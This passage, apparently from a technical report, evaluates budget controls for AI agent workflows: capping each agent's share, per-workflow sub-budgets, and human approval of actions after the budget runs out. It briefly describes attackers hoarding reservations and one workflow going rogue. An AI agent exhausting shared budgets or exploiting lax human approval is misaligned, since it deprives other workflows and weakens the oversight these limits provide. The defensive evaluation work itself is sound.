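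The worst period came after the alarm, when the budget had run out and even routine orders had to wait for the next window. An attacker can cause the same starvation by hoarding reservations, without stealing anything. The runtime can let unsent reservations expire, and it can also use three remedies that Mohammadi tested.

Capping each agent at 5% of the budget reduced the amount attackers could move from $459,000 to $200,000. Giving each workflow a sub-budget protects the other workflows. When one workflow went rogue, another completed 48% of its work under a single shared ledger, and 89% when the runtime limited each workflow to 60% of the budget. These sub-budgets are looser than the fixed quotas in the previous section because they can add up to more than the whole budget, while the company's ledger still enforces the total.

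The third remedy lets a person approve extra actions after the budget has run out, up to 50 in each window. This raised the share of work completed after the alarm to 93% and added $75,000 of exposure. The runtime records that amount in a separate account, and Mohammadi doesn't count it as exceeding the limit because a person accepted it. That is reasonable if reviewers consider each action, but if they approve nearly everything, only the cap on approvals limits the added exposure.
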